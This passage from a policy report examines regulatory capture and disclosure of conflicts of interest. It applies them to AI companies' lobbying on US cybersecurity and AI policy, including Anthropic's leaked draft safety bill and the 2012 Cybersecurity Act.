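The political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff proposed a gentler account in "Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy" (2006). Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if they aim to buy votes or change minds. In Hall and Deardorff's theory, the lobbyist gives an ally free labor: research, drafts, and political intelligence. If a legislator splits 40 hours evenly between AI defenses and the security of industrial controllers, and companies match each hour on AI defenses with an hour of their own staff's work, twice as much gets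 done on AI defenses. The legislator's views haven't changed and nobody has behaved badly, but the office produces a detailed AI bill and a thin controller bill because it had free help with only one. OpenAI's offers of training, technical support, and help in choosing priority sectors could easily work like this. To offset the effect, officials would have to find staff or outside experts for the options that no company will help them with.

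### What it takes to prove capture

With this many theories available, a critic can find capture behind almost any decision, so finding it doesn't explain why the government made that decision. If the government speeds up FedRAMP, a critic can say OpenAI has captured it, and if FedRAMP stays slow, that the older suppliers have. If safety testing becomes mandatory, a critic can say Anthropic has raised a barrier against smaller rivals, and if testing stays voluntary, that OpenAI got what it asked for.

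Scholars of regulation have found capture hard to identify. In The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, Coglianese observed that people on the left see it in weak laws and people on the right see it in strict ones. The economist Roger Noll warned that inferring capture from the existence of winners is tautological, because every regulation moves income from someone to someone else. Stigler had encouraged this reasoning by advising researchers to work out a law's true purpose from its effects.

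Carpenter and Moss responded with a stricter definition. In their version an industry has captured regulation when, by its own intent and action, it directs that regulation "consistently or repeatedly" away from the public interest and toward its own. Anyone who claims this should do three things:

- give an account of the public interest that is specific enough for others to show that it's wrong
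- show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's
- show that the industry meant to cause the shift, and did something effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it

An industry's gain from a rule isn't enough to show capture, because the gain may be accidental or the rule may serve everyone. Motive alone isn't enough either. Carpenter and Moss discuss an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to fight the new Interstate Commerce Commission, since it would come to see things the railroads' way. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured the commission, but it is one interested man's prediction and doesn't show what the commission went on to do.

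Some well-known examples don't meet this standard. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band, which protected existing stations from new competitors. Historians long treated this as a classic example of capture, but Moss and Carpenter report that a closer study found essentially no evidence for it. There was no sign of improper pressure from broadcasters, and every major group, including listeners and radio makers, supported the decision. The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, did come under industry influence. But voters and legislators also wanted it to promote drilling and had given it conflicting aims. The definition therefore excludes some cases, which answers the charge that capture explains everything.

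This standard will miss real cases, as Carpenter and Moss admit. They think the best-documented American example is probably the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes until Congress abolished it, but even there they find proof of industry intent and action elusive. Coglianese lists further difficulties. Lobbying is visible, but its influence is the difference between what officials did and what they would have done otherwise, which nobody can observe. An industry that gets a rule's costs cut from tens of billions of dollars to a few billion is better off than under the original rule but worse off than with no rule. And if the original rule was too strict, the lobbying may have helped the public.

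Sidney Shapiro, a law professor at Wake Forest, would require less evidence of capture than Carpenter. *When the Rule-Makers Are Captured* (The Regulatory Review, 2016) covers a panel where Carpenter presented his definition and Shapiro argued for inferring capture when an agency repeatedly adopts what industry proposes. Shapiro's test is much easier to apply and would catch cases that leave no paper trail. But it would also count an agency as captured if its industry was simply right most of the time, which is plausible in a technical field.

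Carpenter and Moss's standard suits a scholar or journalist making an accusation after the fact. An official deciding whether to buy something doesn't have to accuse anyone. Doubts about an adviser's interest are enough to justify an independent test, because a test costs far less than a bad purchase.

Captured rules differ in how much harm they do. Carpenter and Moss distinguish weak capture, where a rule still does more good than harm despite the industry's influence, from strong capture, where the public would be better off without the rule or with a completely new one. If a security program brings $10 million in benefits and costs $6 million to run, influence that wastes $3 million of those benefits is weak capture, and influence that wastes $5 million is strong. They suspect that weak capture is nearly everywhere and strong capture is rare. A cyber defense program that overpays OpenAI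 by a fifth might still be worth having.

By this standard, nobody has yet shown that AI developers have captured American cybersecurity policy. Lehane put his requests to relax FedRAMP in writing, so OpenAI clearly wanted the changes and acted to get them. It would be harder to show that officials changed course because of him, since they also had their own reasons to want faster approval. A case for capture would also have to show that the change hurt the public. Carpenter has suggested, in ProMarket, measuring the public interest by the laws that Congress has passed, the President has signed and the courts have upheld. For FedRAMP, that would mean asking whether a faster path still gives agencies the protection for government data that Congress wanted. The security record of the services that took that path would provide much of the answer.

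## Experiments on conflicted advice and reviews of sponsored research

Governments usually deal with advisers who have a conflict of interest by making them declare it, so that listeners can discount the advice. Discounting is easy in the cheap-talk model, because the official knows the adviser's bias exactly. Real listeners have to guess the bias, and in experiments they have mostly guessed badly.

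### The coin jars

The best-known test of conflicted advice comes from Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, describes it in full. The researchers split 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University into advisers and estimators. Estimators guessed the value of the coins in each of six jars. They read an adviser's suggested value, then saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Advisers had examined the jar up close and knew that every jar held between $10 and $30. The experimenter shuffled the suggestions each round, so nobody knew whose advice they were getting.

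Estimators earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the truth, less for a worse guess, and nothing if they were off by more than $5. In one group, advisers earned money on the same scale, based on the estimator's accuracy. In the other two groups, advisers earned money only if the estimator guessed too high, from $1 for a guess 50 cents over up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 over. In one of these groups, estimators also read in large bold type that the adviser's pay depended on how high the estimator guessed. All advisers wrote down a private estimate, with a bonus for accuracy, so the researchers could compare what advisers believed with what they recommended.

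| Average per jar | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, estimator doesn't know | Adviser gains from high guesses, estimator knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between suggestion and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
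| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers with a secret conflict gave suggestions $3.32 above their own private estimates. When the estimators knew about the conflict, the gap was $7.10. Those estimators discounted the advice by about $2.50 more, but the suggestions had risen by $4. As a result, they made bigger errors and earned about a fifth less than estimators who didn't know about the conflict.

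Cain gives two reasons why advisers might do this. They may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount the advice. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which psychologists call moral licensing.

The experiment is flawed because the jars held $18.16 on average and nearly everyone guessed too low, so some of the exaggeration pushed estimators toward the truth. With disclosure, the average guess was $18.14, almost exactly right, but estimators in that group still did worse because their guesses were more scattered. Cain therefore also measured errors against what the unconflicted advisers privately believed, which gave errors of $3.41, $4.52 and $6.20 across the three groups. Several of the other differences, including the extra discounting and the higher guesses, could easily be chance. The evidence is firmer that disclosure made the advice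 more exaggerated and the errors larger.

A second experiment in the dissertation avoids the flaw. Its 261 participants estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, and each estimator kept the same adviser throughout. Conflicted advisers exaggerated by about $31,000 when the conflict was not disclosed and $52,000 when it was. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, and this time the difference was clearly not due to chance. But the extra discount was still too small to offset the extra exaggeration, and these estimators earned over a third less per house than those who didn't know.

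In 2019 Sunita Sah published a direct replication of the main study in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, the 2011 follow-up paper by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore. Advisers again gave more biased advice about house prices when they had to disclose their conflict of interest. Disclosure had little or no effect on listeners' estimates, their accuracy or how much they discounted the advice. When Sah pooled her data with the original data, though, she found that disclosure lost listeners money. So the evidence that disclosure makes advisers exaggerate is stronger than the evidence on how listeners respond.

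In a separate series of studies, Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure can also make advice less biased. Disclosure reminds advisers of the norms of their setting, so it reduces bias where they think clients come first and increases it where they think everyone looks after themselves. A company's engineers and its lobbyists may well have different norms, so disclosure may affect their advice differently.

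### Disclosure as a request for a favor

People can know that advice is bad and follow it anyway. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain) reports six experiments in which one person advised a stranger on which of two prize draws to choose. Draw A was plainly better, and 98% of people in a pretest preferred it. Conflicted advisers got a draw of their own only if the stranger chose B. In the first five experiments, the strangers could see every prize.

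In the first experiment, 42% of participants chose B when they didn't know about the conflict. When the adviser disclosed it, 76% chose B, although they trusted the advice less. They reported wanting to help the adviser and feeling uncomfortable about refusing. Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect, because the disclosure works like a request for money from someone standing in front of you. When the prizes were worth more than twice as much, disclosure raised the share choosing B from 30% to 75%.

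The pressure depends on who discloses, and on who is watching:

- In the fourth experiment, 77% chose B when the adviser disclosed the conflict, 60% when the instructions disclosed it and the adviser knew, and 43% when the adviser didn't know that the chooser knew.
- In the fifth, 71% chose B in front of an adviser who had disclosed. After the adviser left and they had a chance to change their minds, 41% still wanted B. Without disclosure, only 21% chose B.

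A cooling-off period therefore removed much of the pressure, though not all of it. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) found that people also feel pressure because they worry that turning down advice after a disclosure will look like an accusation of dishonesty. An official who rejects a company's proposal in a meeting with its team has a similar problem, and will probably see the team again next month.

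### Does it help to be an expert?

Most officials know more about their subject than the students in the experiment knew about the jar of coins. Cain expects disclosure to work better for experienced repeat players who know how much to discount conflicted advice, including "managers in government agencies," though he didn't test this.

Medical journals ask authors to declare conflicts of interest so that readers can adjust, but the evidence on whether this works is discouraging. *Study: Conflict of Interest Disclosures Don't Alter the Recommendations of Peer Reviewers* (Maderer, 2019), written for Carnegie Mellon, reports that peer reviewers, the experts who judge a paper before publication, gave the same recommendations whether or not they saw the declarations. Their ratings of the paper's methods, conclusions and objectivity didn't change either. *Biased Advice* (Robertson, 2010) describes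 a trial in which physicians read summaries of drug studies, and disclosed conflicts made no significant difference to how likely they were to prescribe the drug.

In *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (2021), Rose, Sah, Robertson and colleagues ran a field experiment with 1,903 patients at an American hospital, some of whom received letters about their doctors' ties to industry. The letters informed patients about the ties but didn't affect their decisions.

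The reviewers and physicians may have had good reasons not to adjust. They couldn't tell from a declared conflict whether a particular result was wrong, or by how much.

### A second opinion

Robertson, a law professor, repeated the coin-jar task online with photographs and gave people advice he simulated from the averages in the original experiment. He measured errors against what the unconflicted advisers had believed.

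| What the person received | Average error |
|---|---|
| One conflicted adviser, no disclosure | $4.85 |
| One conflicted adviser, with disclosure | $6.49 |
| One conflicted and one unbiased adviser, no disclosure | $3.97 |
| One conflicted and one unbiased adviser, with disclosure | $2.75 |
| One unbiased adviser who says so | $3.56 |
| One unbiased adviser with a false warning of a conflict | $4.77 |

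People with a single adviser made bigger errors when the adviser's conflict of interest was disclosed, partly because Robertson used the more exaggerated advice that disclosure had produced in the original experiment. When people also had an unbiased adviser, disclosure helped because they knew whom to rely on. The second opinion cut the error by more than half. Errors were $3.56 when people heard the unbiased adviser first, and smaller when they heard that adviser last.

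When the advice was sound, people who received a false warning with it relied on it less and made bigger errors. Robertson points out that, in practice, warnings often accompany sound advice. If a surgeon with no conflict would recommend an operation to 70% of patients, and a conflicted one recommends it to 85%, most of the patients who hear the warning are getting the advice they would have gotten anyway. Likewise, a utility that needs an AI defense and hears about one from the company that sells it is getting advice that an independent adviser would also have given.

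People with no adviser missed the true value by $11.65, compared with $6.69 for estimators with a conflicted adviser in the original experiment. The comparison is rough because Robertson's participants saw only small photographs. Officials who ignore everything companies say may make worse judgments than officials who believe too much of it.

Repeated dealings help in some experiments but not in others. Sah and colleagues cite studies in which disclosure reduced bias when the same pair kept meeting and reputation mattered, or when listeners could punish an adviser. In Cain's house-price experiment, pairs stayed together for four rounds and learned the true prices of two houses along the way, but this did not improve their results. For *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure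 can make things worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. AI companies compete for clients, but none of them gains by advising against AI defenses altogether.

### Who pays for the research

Companies' policy papers also contain evidence, such as results from their own tests. Medicine has the best measurements of how funding affects results, because it has thousands of similar trials and most reports list who paid for them.

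The largest comparison is a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. It combined 75 papers covering more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Industry-funded studies of drugs and devices reported both favorable results and favorable conclusions roughly 1.3 times as often as other studies. If 60 out of 100 independent studies favored a treatment, about 78 out of 100 company-funded ones would.

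Lundh and colleagues also checked the studies for standard signs of bias, such as poor methods of assigning patients to treatments. On most of these the company-funded studies looked no worse than the others, and on blinding (keeping people from knowing who got which treatment) they looked slightly better, so a reader who checked only the methods wouldn't have found the difference. A company can run a careful trial that it expects to favor its drug, for example by testing it against a weak alternative. It may also fund trials mainly when it has good reason to think the drug works, in which case some of the gap isn't bias.

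More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials. The results favored the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. These are the most cited trials, so some failures are probably missing from both groups.

Reviews can have the same problem, which matters for officials who read them instead of the underlying studies. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* looked at reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by sweetener companies were favorable, compared with one of the 23 without industry sponsorship, though four reviews is a tiny sample. Most reviews in both groups had a high risk of bias, so the quality ratings didn't distinguish the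 sponsored reviews from the others.

Animal studies of statins, the cholesterol drugs, are an exception. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports that independent researchers found larger benefits than companies did. One plausible reason is that a company deciding whether to pay for human trials wants accurate results. Even so, 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies reached conclusions favoring the drug, compared with 21 of 28 others, though that gap could be due to chance. Officials reading a developer's report should therefore look at the numbers before the conclusions. They should probably also give more weight to tests the developer ran for its own decisions than to tests it ran for buyers.

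### Reading a company's policy paper

Officials already know that OpenAI sells AI, so when they read its proposals they are in the same position as the estimators who saw the note in bold type and still discounted too little. A more useful declaration would say which recommendations the company gains from, and roughly how much. This would help with Lehane's proposed requirement that suppliers have their own top-20 model, because the requirement's benefit to OpenAI is easy to miss.

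The coin-jar advisers also knew they were exaggerating, while most people who write policy papers at AI companies presumably believe what they write. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. If so, officials may discount a sincere company's advice even less than the students did.

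The numbers in a conflicted proposal are a particular risk. In an experiment from Cain's dissertation, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some were told that the figure came from someone trying to push their answer up or down, but the warning made no significant difference, and their answers still followed the figure. Lehane's figures for how long FedRAMP approval takes could have this effect on anyone who reads them before making their own estimate. A simple protection is for agency staff to write down their own estimates before they open the submission.

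Drug companies generally have to register trials in advance and show regulators the data before they can sell a drug, and security vendors mostly don't face such rules. If company funding is associated with favorable results even in drug research, the gap could easily be larger for tests of AI defenses, where the vendor often chooses the test and decides whether to publish the result. But a trial of a new drug usually can't start without the company that makes it, while an agency can test a security product without the vendor by hiring someone else to attack the agency's network and checking whether the product detects the attack.

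Officials also have an advantage over the students because the same companies come back every year. By the summer of 2027, an agency that recorded the August letter's forecast of a surge in AI-enabled attacks can check it against its own incident records.

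## Statistical studies of lobbying and rulemaking

Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to show that policy moved toward an industry's interests and that the industry plausibly caused the move. Political scientists have tried for decades to measure such moves, mostly in American rulemaking, which is well documented. An agency usually publishes a draft of a binding rule and takes comments before issuing the final version. A researcher can record what the draft required and what each commenter wanted, then check which way the final text moved.

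Suppose a draft rule gives utilities 24 hours to report a break-in. Forty companies ask for 72 hours, five consumer groups ask for 12, and the final rule allows 48. A researcher would record this as a move toward business. With several dozen rules, the researcher can test whether rules usually move the way business wants, and whether they move further in that direction when business sends a larger share of the comments.

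### Business comments and final rules

Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules and other commenters did not. Business had more influence when it sent a larger share of the comments. Because the sample of rules is small, the direction of the effect is more reliable than any estimate of its size. Earlier studies had found little sign of a business advantage, according to Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*.

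The advantage probably depends on which branch of government is paying attention. *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Yackee, 2006) studied 40 rules and 1,444 comments from interest groups, and found that attention from Congress limited the groups' influence, while attention from the President did not. Congress has watched AI security closely since the July incidents, but few members will read the terms of a temporary FedRAMP waiver.

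Businesses may also do well because their comments are useful to officials. In a survey that Tran and colleagues cite, 115 former Environmental Protection Agency regulators said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Both are expensive to produce, and regulated companies often already have them.

Officials may discuss a comment without doing what it asks. Tran and colleagues also describe a study by Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the agency made no accompanying change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially from well-resourced groups, which Love thinks they did to protect the rules in court. A company that counts how often an agency mentions it would therefore overestimate its own influence.

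Important rules also pass through the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office that reviews them before publication and meets with outside groups. In *Influence and the Administrative Process* (2015), Haeder and Yackee studied more than 1,500 reviewed rules. Rules were more likely to change when groups had lobbied, and in particular when only business groups had. Haeder and Yackee didn't find the same for public interest groups, but they later noted in The Regulatory Review's *OIRA's Impact on Rulemaking* (2020) that these groups had lobbied unopposed in only a handful of cases, so the comparison is lopsided.

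The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that favors stronger regulation, reported in *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* that 65% of the people who attended OIRA meetings represented regulated industries and 12% represented public interest groups. Rules that were the subject of a meeting were 29% more likely to change. If 50 of every 100 rules without a meeting changed, for example, about 65 of every 100 with one would.

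### Why agreement doesn't prove influence

Some of that 29% is probably not due to the meetings, because companies ask for meetings about the rules they expect to fight over, and those rules might change a lot anyway.

Studies of comments have the same problem. In the example of the 24-hour deadline, the agency may have settled on 48 hours before any comments arrived, and published a stricter draft to leave itself room to concede. Its staff may have learned from utilities' incident records that 24 hours was impossible. Or the companies' lawyers may have heard that the agency was wavering and asked for a change they already expected to get. In each case the researcher would record a win for business that the comments didn't cause.

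The method can also miss influence. If a company persuades officials before they write the draft, the draft already suits the company, and it requests no changes in its comment. The researcher then sees no change between the draft and the final rule. If a company persuades an agency never to propose a rule, there are no documents to compare.

Haeder and Yackee's design avoids some of this. They argue that the President's staff have had plenty of chances to shape a rule before it reaches OIRA, so a late change that follows lobbying is somewhat more likely to be due to the lobbying. The evidence is better still when a final text contains an odd detail that only one company asked for, since officials could easily have thought of a general goal like "buy AI faster" themselves. Tran and colleagues report that broader studies, which use software to compare large numbers of comments with final rules,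 find weak associations at best.

### Contacts, money and the status quo

Companies also pay lobbyists to speak to officials directly, and they could be paying for the lobbyist's knowledge or connections. *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) separates the two by examining what lobbyists do when a politician they have ties to changes committees. If a senator moves from the health committee to the defense committee, a lobbyist who sells knowledge of health policy should keep working on health. Bertrand and colleagues found that lobbyists tended to follow the politician to the new subject.

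Expertise also mattered, since even politicians of the other party listened to one group of experts. But connections raised lobbyists' pay more consistently than expertise did. Officials therefore have reason to ask why a particular person is at a meeting. An engineer who tested the model has information the official lacks, while a former colleague hired by the company last year may offer only a personal connection.

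None of this means that the richer side usually wins. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) tracked a random sample of 98 Washington lobbying issues for four years. The resources on each side predicted the outcome only weakly, and on most issues policy didn't change at all. One reason is that rich and poor groups often end up on the same side. Another is that existing policy already reflects earlier fights, which the wealthy may have won, so a bank that lobbies heavily and sees no change may have got what it wanted.

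Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014) reports that historians of American policy often credit significant changes to advocacy groups that claim to speak for the public, although businesses and trade associations are far more numerous. But historians tend to write about landmark laws and rarely mention changes to contract terms.

The AI developers want to change the status quo in some areas and keep it in others. They want changes to procurement, so inertia works against them there. There is little federal law on AI safety, so a developer that prefers to keep it that way only has to help stop bills. If OpenAI failed to get its FedRAMP requests, an official could underestimate its influence over safety law.

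OpenAI's and Anthropic's reported lobbying is growing from a small base. According to federal disclosure filings, OpenAI spent $260,000 in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic went from $280,000 to $720,000. Each reported roughly $3 million for 2025. Meta reported more than $24 million for 2024. These totals leave out policy papers, open letters, gifts to think tanks and state-level lobbying.

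They also leave out campaign money, which involves much larger sums. Leading the Future, a political action committee that wants light, uniform national rules for AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger AI safeguards.

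### Studies of AI companies

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, an early study of the subject, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences policy. Fifteen described agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials take up. Thirteen described direct advocacy, ten described influence over academic research, and nine described management of the information that reaches officials. Seven mentioned the industry's high status, and seven mentioned its influence on the media. The experts worried mostly that capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that put some goals ahead of others.

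These are the experts' opinions about how influence works. Wei and colleagues didn't measure whether any decision came out differently. But comparing draft and final rules can't detect agenda-setting, the form of influence the experts mentioned most. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) looks for it in testimony from six hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The study sorts the testimony by theme to see which shared ideas about AI and the public interest came from industry.

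Tran and colleagues collected the largest set of documents, 13,698 comments on 40 AI dockets (the public files for proposed rules and requests for information) from ten federal agencies. They removed mass mailings and very short comments, which left 2,664. About four-fifths of the very short comments came from individuals. They used language models to extract every source that the remaining comments cited, and checked samples by hand.

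In comments of the same length, businesses cited significantly less research and law than universities, governments and civil society groups did. This counts somewhat against Wagner's theory of information capture, in which companies overwhelm officials with technical material. Tran and colleagues conclude that this kind of capture probably does not happen through comments alone.

That conclusion is reasonable but narrower than it sounds. Tran and colleagues deliberately removed supporting material attached to comments, such as reports, but attaching such material is one obvious way to overwhelm an agency. A company also has little need to cite research in a comment if its staff will explain the same point at a meeting. And a developer's most useful evidence, such as its own test results, may not appear as a citation.

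Every type of commenter cited its own work, but a small cluster of organizations produced over half of the self-citations. Agency staff can spot self-citation in minutes by sorting a comment's footnotes by author. Tran and colleagues cite a similar pattern in tobacco regulation, where a study by Hemmerich and colleagues found that opponents of federal rules relied more than supporters did on sources that had conflicts of interest or hadn't been peer reviewed.

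### The AI Action Plan

The White House received more than 10,000 comments on its AI Action Plan and published the plan in July 2025. The table compares what OpenAI and Anthropic asked for on government adoption with the steps in the plan.

| Request | Steps in the plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: faster FedRAMP approval, and trials on real data before approval | No FedRAMP change among the steps on government adoption | Dropped |
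| OpenAI: quicker contracts with frontier labs | A purchasing "toolbox", run by the General Services Administration, that lets any agency choose among several models | Altered |
| OpenAI: a voluntary "front door" with protection from liability, including under state laws | Security evaluations in partnership with developers; less federal AI funding for states with burdensome AI laws; no liability shield | Altered |
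| OpenAI: public money for custom national security models | No such step among those on government or defense adoption | Dropped |
| Anthropic: add AI wherever federal staff process text, images, audio or video | Access to frontier language models, with training, for all staff whose work could benefit | Largely taken up |
| Anthropic: substantial AI purchases in the President's Budget | No sums | Dropped |
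| Anthropic: a working group on changing the Federal Acquisition Regulation | No such group | Dropped |
| Anthropic: procurement rules that push suppliers toward better security | A procurement rule against ideological bias in models | Replaced |
| Anthropic: government capacity to test powerful models | Government evaluations of frontier models for national security risks | Taken up |

The general requests were the most successful. The plan would give nearly every federal employee who could use a frontier model access to one, which is worth a great deal to both companies. The plan omitted or changed most of the specific requests, including everything OpenAI had asked for on FedRAMP.

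The step on employee access was not necessarily a win for Anthropic, because the administration already wanted agencies to use more AI when the companies wrote to it. The President had ordered the plan in January 2025 with the stated aim of American dominance in AI. FedRAMP is an example of how a match between a company's proposal and government action can mislead. The program announced an overhaul to speed up approvals on March 24, eleven days after OpenAI's submission, but it is very unlikely to have designed the overhaul in that time.

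In the case of the replaced request, the administration did use its buying power to set a condition, but it concerned political bias, not security. That is fairly good evidence that officials were following their own priorities, at least on this point.

### The bill that Anthropic circulated

The public rarely sees the text that a company hands to legislators. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of an AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

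Under the draft bill described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. Independent evaluators would register with Commerce, check the developers' models, and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The bill would override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

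Anthropic had already published a framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which the draft was meant to put into legal language. There the company called for standards for evaluators and for a government able to block or deter models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. It also warned against overly broad regulatory power. Critics thought the draft did much more to address that warning than to carry out the company's other proposals.

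In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Both would require outside evaluators. Under Anthropic's version, the evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. A rule that the fee can't depend on the result doesn't prevent this, because a strict auditor can still lose the next contract.

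The blocking provision drew the angriest response. The court would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it would not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. He also thought the draft would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a model than it is under current law, because it would stop states from suspending models over catastrophic risk.

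Hashim also found improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including good provisions on the companies' own security and on models that escape containment. The bill placed real burdens on developers, so it wasn't simply an attempt to avoid regulation, but it limited the government where enforcement would hurt a developer most.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and disputes a long reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said that policymakers had wanted to see the framework in bill form and that Anthropic had shared the draft with a few congressional offices. He called the wording on state laws "not precise enough," promised to revise it, and said states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators. He defended a meaningful test in court because the power to halt a model is substantial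 and open to abuse, but agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody uses the power. He said the damage thresholds came from California law and might need another look.

Cimino has a point about abuse. The government had already blocked one of Anthropic's models, Fable 5, in what Mowshowitz calls a terrible ad hoc fashion. Mowshowitz takes that risk seriously, but he would let the government take a model down first and argue in court afterward, since some AI accidents can't be undone. He thinks Anthropic put its business interests first. Anthropic's fear of arbitrary power may well be sincere, but it also suits the company's business, so the reply doesn't show which of the two shaped the draft.

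In December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he hadn't read the text and that his team had gone further than intended (EconoTimes, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, 2026). Some offices had asked for legislative language, and the team wrote a complete document. This is close to the free labor that Hall and Deardorff describe, and it lets the company's lawyers choose the defaults, such as which harms a judge must weigh.

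The leak let people with opposed interests read those defaults line by line, and within four days Anthropic had promised changes. Congressional staff could get much of the same benefit without a leak by showing a company's draft to its critics, and perhaps its rivals, before using it. The Information reported in *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* that Anthropic disagreed with Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts proposal to make developers hire independent evaluators every four months. Each company would therefore have had a reason to point out what the others had left out.

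## Case histories: how industry has shaped cybersecurity standards

The public saw Anthropic's draft bill only because someone leaked it. Older disputes over cybersecurity rules left fuller records, including successive versions of the text, company letters and, in one case, a decade of results. Two American and two European disputes show how industry advice became part of a rule or kept one from passing, and what happened afterward.

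### The Cybersecurity Act of 2012

In February 2012 Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill to set security standards for privately owned infrastructure such as power grids. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq (2012), the bill would have had the Department of Homeland Security identify systems whose failure could cause mass casualties, catastrophic economic damage or severe harm to national security, and set performance requirements for them. Owners could decide how to meet the requirements, but every year they would have to certify that they had done so or submit to an outside assessment. Owners would face fines if they didn't comply and would be protected from punitive damages after an attack if they did.

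Two days later the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents more than 3 million businesses and organizations, sent Tom Ridge to testify against the bill. Ridge had been the first Secretary of Homeland Security, the department that would run the program. In *Securing America's Future* (Ridge, 2012), he predicted that flexible rules would become rigid and that companies would shift their attention from security to compliance. He also argued that if regulation made companies' defenses alike, attackers who got past one company's could get past the others'. He thought outside audits would cost too much, especially for small businesses, and that a duty to report incidents would give officials more data than they could handle. The Chamber instead wanted a law on sharing threat information, with legal protection for companies that shared it and a ban on regulators using it.

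Ridge's worry about compliance was reasonable, since a company can pass an audit and still be easy to break into. His point about small businesses was weaker, because the bill covered only systems whose failure would be a disaster. The Chamber's members stood to avoid audits and fines, and the law Ridge asked for would have protected them from lawsuits without requiring them to secure anything.

The sponsors didn't have the 60 votes they needed to end debate, so in July they made the standards voluntary. Under the revised bill, the U.S. Senate's *Cybersecurity Act of 2012* (2012), industry councils would propose security practices for each sector, and a council of federal agencies would review and adopt them. An owner could join the program by swearing under penalty of perjury that it followed the practices, or by submitting an outside assessment. Participants would get protection from punitive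 damages, faster security clearances, and priority for technical help.

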